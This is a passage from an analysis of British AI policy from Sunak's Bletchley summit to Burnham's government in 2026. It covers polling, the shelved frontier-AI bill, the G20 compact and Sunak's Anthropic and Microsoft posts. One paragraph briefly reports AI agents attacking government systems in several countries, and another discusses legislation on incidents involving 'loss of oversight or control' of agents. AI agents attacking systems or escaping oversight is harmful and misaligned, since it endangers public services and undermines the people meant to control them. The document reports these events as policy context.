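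A week later Prospect's *Weakness is Rishi Sunak's biggest problem* (2024) reported that most voters thought he was weak. It urged him to take risks to show that he could handle the big issues. He had already tried something like this at Bletchley, where he wanted to look like a leader who faced up to hard subjects. If the summit had changed any voters' minds about him, it had not changed enough to show up in his ratings.

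The follow-up summit in Seoul began the next day. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, led a session by video link on 21 May, and the British government announced that 16 AI companies had made new safety commitments. Donelan was in Seoul on 22 May for the ministers' meeting. That afternoon, Sunak called a general election for 4 July.

The timing suggests that AI was not No 10's main priority by then. New figures that morning showed inflation at 2.3%, close to the Bank of England's target, and Sunak wanted to campaign on the economy. An election announcement was bound to push an AI summit out of the news, but he evidently did not think this was a reason to wait.

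Both main parties mentioned AI in their manifestos but gave it little prominence. The Conservatives promised to continue investing more than £1.5 billion in large computing clusters, partly to support research into the safe use of AI. This was close to what the government had already announced for the Edinburgh supercomputer and the AI Research Resource. The party also wanted more AI in the NHS and the civil service. Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, a ban on making sexually explicit deepfakes, and easier planning rules for data centres.

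The parties therefore still differed on regulation, but neither leader made much use of it. In their two televised debates, Sunak and Starmer argued mostly about tax, immigration and public services. Sunak's best-known line was a disputed claim that Labour would cost each household £2,000 in extra tax. Leaflets are harder to generalise about because local campaigns produced their own, though candidates had little reason to give space to AI, which voters seldom raised.

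Sunak's broader claim to be the safer choice also suffered. On 6 June he left the D-Day anniversary events in Normandy early and had to apologise the next day. During the campaign his net favourability fell to −56, with 19% favourable and 75% unfavourable (YouGov, *The prime minister's net favourability rating hits another record low*). His lowest score was −57 (YouGov, *Ahead of the budget, Keir Starmer and Rachel Reeves' favourability ratings fall*, 2025). Boris Johnson's score never fell below −53, but Liz Truss's reached −70.

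In the general election eight months after the summit, the Conservatives won 121 seats, the fewest in their history, and Labour won 411. Donelan lost her seat. The Conservatives took 23.7% of the vote, about the same as the 23% or 24% they had in polls during the week of the summit.

### Was the summit ever meant to win votes?

If Sunak did not hold the summit to win votes, the polls cannot show that it failed. Gill, who judged it a success, thought voters were unlikely to notice it much.

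The polls suggest that Sunak had aims other than winning votes. He focused on the risks of the most advanced models, which only 18% of people thought of first. A prime minister looking for votes would have talked about jobs and online fraud and invited the Trades Union Congress.

But this does not explain why Sunak appealed for voters' trust at the Royal Society, or why his government polled the public about a safety institute before he announced it. Neither the appeal nor the polling would have persuaded the US or China to sign a declaration.

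Most likely, Sunak cared about the subject and his team also looked for some benefit at home. They may not have expected anyone to vote on AI, and only hoped that Sunak would look more serious and competent. That would have been a sensible aim, but success should have shown up in his personal ratings, and it did not.

The ratings don't show that Sunak's interview with Musk harmed him either, although commentators thought it had made him look ridiculous and Labour used it to call him out of touch. Ipsos found that 51% of people had an unfavourable view of him in the days before the interview, and 52% did three weeks later. The public seems to have paid little attention to the interview or the declaration.

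## What happened to the summit's promises and to Sunak after the election?

Labour won the 2024 election promising a law on powerful AI models, which Sunak had declined to write, but by December 2026 it had still not introduced one. Its ministers kept Sunak's institute and adopted much of his argument for waiting, though they seldom mentioned him. Sunak took advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic, and later wished he had talked to voters more about how AI would change their lives.

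### Starmer's missing bill

Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Keir Starmer was expected to announce a bill in the King's Speech of July 2024, but his government removed it at the last minute and gave no reason, according to Nover in *From Sunak to Starmer*. The speech included plans for bills on cyber security and digital information instead. One technology executive told the Financial Times that ministers probably had not wanted to "upset their growth narrative". Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, said the reason was that departments get only a limited number of bills in a session and AI was a lower priority.

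According to SEC Newgate, a communications consultancy, ministers then put off regulation in favour of a "comprehensive" bill that might not appear until mid-2026, while more than 100 MPs and peers called for urgent rules on frontier AI. In February 2026, the Hindustan Times article *India, UK bet on sovereignty to define the AI race* still described momentum building towards a law that year. On the left, Hansen's *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI* argued that Labour had soon abandoned its pledge for a much weaker "Regulating for Growth" Bill from the technology secretary, Liz Kendall.

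Labour did act on a smaller promise, to ban sexually explicit deepfakes. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The ban covers one harmful use of AI, whereas the larger promise concerned the companies that build the models.

### Burnham changes his mind about AI

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, described AI as "largely peripheral" for him at first. That soon changed as AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that people in the industry thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The day before, the Labour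 MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligent systems (UnHerd, 2026).

Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree one set of global standards for frontier AI. Hughes reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that officials had also threatened developers with legislation if they were not open about new models.

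Narayan, whom Burnham had given a seat at the cabinet table, sounded less eager to legislate. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that he wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". At the Labour conference he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A technology lawyer quoted in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed books risks a lawsuit from their owners, but that risk falls short of a ban.

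A fortnight later, Narayan's position had shifted slightly. In a speech on 12 October, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." In a statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he wrote that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess their own risks, the same complaint Sunak had made about companies "marking their own homework". Narayan promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

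A week later, on 19 October, the government went further and tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had appeared in the King's Speech of 2024 when the AI bill did not. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the new clause would give ministers "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order tests and punish refusals. But Miller, an executive whose firm monitors its own AI agents, thought the clause did too little. His opinion piece, *Cyber security*, said it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, so it doesn't cover near misses. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would catch, he said he might have to write to her.

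Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* helps to explain the disagreement. The government said it wanted to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats, and it left further rules to secondary legislation after consulting industry. The clause could therefore become either of the things its critics described. Either way, it is much narrower than the manifesto promised, because it reaches developers through the security of essential services such as energy and water.

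In November a cross-party committee of MPs called for a broader AI law. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten gaps the committee found, including the lack of any legal power to access models. The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause dangerous training and prohibit releases. The institute would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

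Burnham did not adopt the idea. On 30 November he told senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20. In the version the Prime Minister's Office published, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wanted governments to agree that humans must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, that developers must report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check them, and that AI must stay out of the hands of bad actors. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair. At home, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing.

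### Where the dividing line went

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the fullest defence yet of Labour's position. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just suggested that developers must allow independent testing, and a BBC interviewer asked Reynolds whether the law could force them to. He replied that Britain might then lose access to the best models, which would be "counterproductive", according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He thought people wanted "emotionally satisfying" steps, and said that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having companies but no rules.

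Three years earlier Labour had called Sunak "inaction man" for saying something similar, but Reynolds had a different reason. Sunak argued that nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not understand. That excuse is weaker now that the government employs more than 100 specialists who have tested dozens of models. Reynolds's worry about access applies however well the government understands the technology.

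When Peter Kyle promised binding rules in 2023, he could point out that the United States had moved first, but Donald Trump has since scrapped Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Hours before Burnham's speech at the UN, Trump told the same assembly that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, said Britain wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because of its special access to American models.

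The evidence that Britain would lose that access if it passed a law is weaker. Smith, who shares Reynolds's fear, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no AI act at the time, so the EU's act could explain at most the four-point difference. A difference of that size would be a nuisance for businesses but hardly a loss of access. However, the figures cover public releases, and companies may find it easier to withdraw the institute's early access to unreleased models. Reynolds also spoke as if frontier AI were developed only abroad, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and would be within reach of a British law.

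The policy difference that divided the parties in 2023 barely outlasted Labour's first month in office. The Conservatives still hold roughly Sunak's position. In July 2026 their leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned that AI firms "won't come here" if Britain overregulated, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Kemi Badenoch*. Labour ministers moved towards that position, and most of the pressure for a law now comes from Labour MPs, including Sobel and Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that proposed the AI safety bill. In November 2023, Greg Clark, a Conservative committee chairman, urged a Conservative minister to legislate. Support for a law seems to depend more on whether politicians are ministers than on their party. Ministers of both parties have wanted the AI companies' investment and cooperation, and backbenchers have less to lose by annoying the companies.

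### Who claims Bletchley?

In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the work of the AI Security Institute had "established the UK as a world leader in AI security". Sunak's ministers had made almost the same boast about the summit a week after it closed, so the credit has passed to the institute that came out of it.

In his speech that day, Narayan said that Britain had a proud history of bringing brilliant minds together, "from the codebreakers at Bletchley Park to the scientists and engineers" at the institute, without mentioning the summit that connected the two. Burnham's office did not refer to the summit either when it announced the Manchester Compact, though Burnham was proposing another international agreement on AI risks named after an English place. He has also adopted a tone similar to Sunak's, asking people to be "concerned" but not "alarmed".

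The warmest cross-party moment came in February 2026 at the Delhi summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley, when David Lammy, then Starmer's deputy, shared a stage with Sunak to promote Britain to AI leaders. Hindustan Times wrote that Lammy had "maintained policy continuity" and built on foundations laid under Sunak, including the summit and the 2023 white paper, but it did not quote Lammy saying so. Lammy talked about trade, visas and the wish of both Britain and India to have their own AI capability. Still, a deputy prime minister does not usually share a platform abroad with the man his party defeated, and by appearing beside Sunak, Lammy gave him some credit.

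Sunak has been more generous to Labour. In 2026 he told The House, Parliament's weekly magazine, that Starmer's ministers were broadly doing the right things, and he had met both Kyle and Kendall. The interview, *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), also reported his view that Starmer had largely followed the Sunak government's hands-off approach, which Labour had criticised in 2023.

People outside party politics more readily credit both parties. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, an article for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that "multiple Conservative and Labour governments" had built up Britain's expertise over three years, with the institute as the anchor. They also counted more than 12,500 people working in the country's growing business of checking AI systems. In July 2024, Scott Bade of Eurasia Group had predicted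 that Labour would keep the standing Sunak had won but lower it "a peg or two". This proved correct under Starmer but no longer held under Burnham by November 2026.

Labour and the Conservatives therefore now both support the institute, but Labour ministers draw on the summit without naming it. The unkept promise to legislate may be one reason, since praising Sunak's summit would lead people to ask what had changed since they attacked him for it. The focus of the summits has also changed. The first was about catastrophic risk, Paris in 2025 leaned towards economic opportunity, and Delhi dealt with the gap between rich and poor countries. The next will be in Geneva in 2027, but Burnham is putting his effort into the G20.

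Burnham will find it harder than Sunak did to get the great powers to agree. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wrote for Chatham House that Britain could lead on global guardrails only if the United States and China joined. Sunak got both to sign a non-binding text, but the American president was friendlier then. The Guardian's Robert Booth compared Burnham's hopes with Gordon Brown's efforts in the financial crisis, after which Brown lost the 2010 election.

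### The posts at Microsoft and Anthropic

Sunak stayed in Parliament as the MP for Richmond after the election. In October 2025 the government published official advice on two part-time jobs he wanted, as a senior adviser to Anthropic and to Microsoft. It came from the committee that then vetted the jobs of former ministers, in the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic and a second *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft. The committee thought people could reasonably worry that a former prime minister would give either company unfair access to the government, and it set nearly identical conditions:

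- He must never use privileged information from his time in office.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the British government for either company, use his contacts for its benefit, or start any contact with the government on its behalf.
- For the same two years, he must not advise on government contracts, and must keep to strategy, economics and geopolitics.

The two years ran from July 2024, so all but the first condition lapsed in July 2026, about a fortnight before Burnham took office. A separate parliamentary ban on paid lobbying applies for as long as Sunak is an MP. Starmer had decided to abolish the committee, and according to the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck* it closed on 12 October 2025, three days after the date on Sunak's letters. Barber noted in *Rishi Sunak takes on paid adviser roles at Microsoft and AI firm*, for the left-wing site Left Foot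 Forward, that critics had long called it "toothless".

Sunak told the committee that he would give his pay from both companies to The Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife, and that he would not benefit financially from the Microsoft post. Barber put Sunak's earnings from other second jobs since the election at more than half a million pounds.

### What the jobs prove about 2023

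Labour's 2023 charge that Sunak was after a job on the American west coast proved accurate as a forecast. He later went to work for two American technology companies, Anthropic in San Francisco and Microsoft near Seattle.

The accusation was about Sunak's motive, though, and his later jobs are weak evidence of that. A prime minister angling for a job would probably have taken one afterwards, but so would one who simply liked technology, became known for it and then lost an election, because companies want advisers like that. An approach from a company before the election would have been better evidence, as would a decision in office that favoured a future employer.

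The committee found neither. Sunak told it that Anthropic contacted him only after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition, a year after the summit. Officials knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic or Microsoft, and the committee recorded that he had met Anthropic once, at a roundtable in May 2023. His government also passed a competition law in 2024 that gave the regulator new powers over the largest technology firms. Microsoft's cloud business was an obvious candidate for those powers, so Sunak would have had little reason to want the law if he had been hoping to work for Microsoft.

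The letters do not fully clear Sunak. The account of who approached whom is his own. His one meeting with Anthropic was important because he used it to persuade the leading laboratories to open their models to British testers. The committee was looking for decisions made in expectation of a job, so its check would not cover a general policy of light regulation that suited the whole industry. It also noted that some of his initiatives could be seen as helping Anthropic or Microsoft, at least indirectly.

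Microsoft is the more awkward of the two companies for Sunak, because he announced its £2.5 billion investment in Britain in November 2023 and the government spends about £1.4 billion a year on its products. But governments welcome such investments whoever is prime minister. Giving away the fees weakens the idea that he acted for money, although he still gains influence and an interesting job. He has not taken a post from Elon Musk, so the theory that he interviewed Musk to get one has gained no support. His critics guessed his next career correctly but have still not shown that it shaped his conduct at Bletchley.

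### What Sunak wished he had said

In his 2026 interview with The House, given while Starmer was fighting for his political survival, Sunak said he wished he had done more on AI and "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming". He wished he had explained how it would work for families and public services, and reassured people, because "there's a lot of anxiety out there".

Sunak had promised voters "peace of mind", but the reassurance he offered at the Royal Society was mainly about terrorists, bioweapons and the loss of human control. By his own account, it left out AI's everyday effects on people's work, their children's prospects and the services they use. Polls at the time were consistent with this.

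He also said that a prime minister can have only a handful of personal priorities that the whole country knows about, and that AI should be one of three. None of his own five pledges of January 2023 mentioned AI, and he turned to the subject in public only that summer.

Sunak's view of jobs has also changed since he described AI to Musk as a "co-pilot". By 2026 he thought AI might affect jobs differently from earlier technologies. Electricity took about 70 years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months, so old jobs could disappear before new ones arrived. AI also affects so many kinds of work at once that people might have nowhere obvious to move. He did not call this certain, but said it was "not so implausible that a leader should just assume the best". His own message to the country about jobs had largely done that. He now suggests shifting the tax system in favour of labour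 and teaching people to use AI, which would have been a more substantial message for worried workers than anything he offered in 2023.

Sunak expresses regret in the interview, but he does not say that he should have passed a law, invited the unions or talked less about extinction. He presents the failure as one of explanation, and he is not a neutral judge. He warned that low public trust might lead countries to regulate or ban the technology, or simply not adopt it, and the companies he advises would suffer if they did. Elliott described him as "paid to keep the regulators at bay". That is unfair, because his terms barred him from lobbying the British government and he gives the fees away, but he does now advise companies that regulation could affect.

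Sunak may also be too hopeful about what more speeches would have achieved, because by late 2023 few voters were listening to him on any subject. But he knew at the time that they wanted to hear about their jobs, since he had told Musk on stage that people asked him about them most often.
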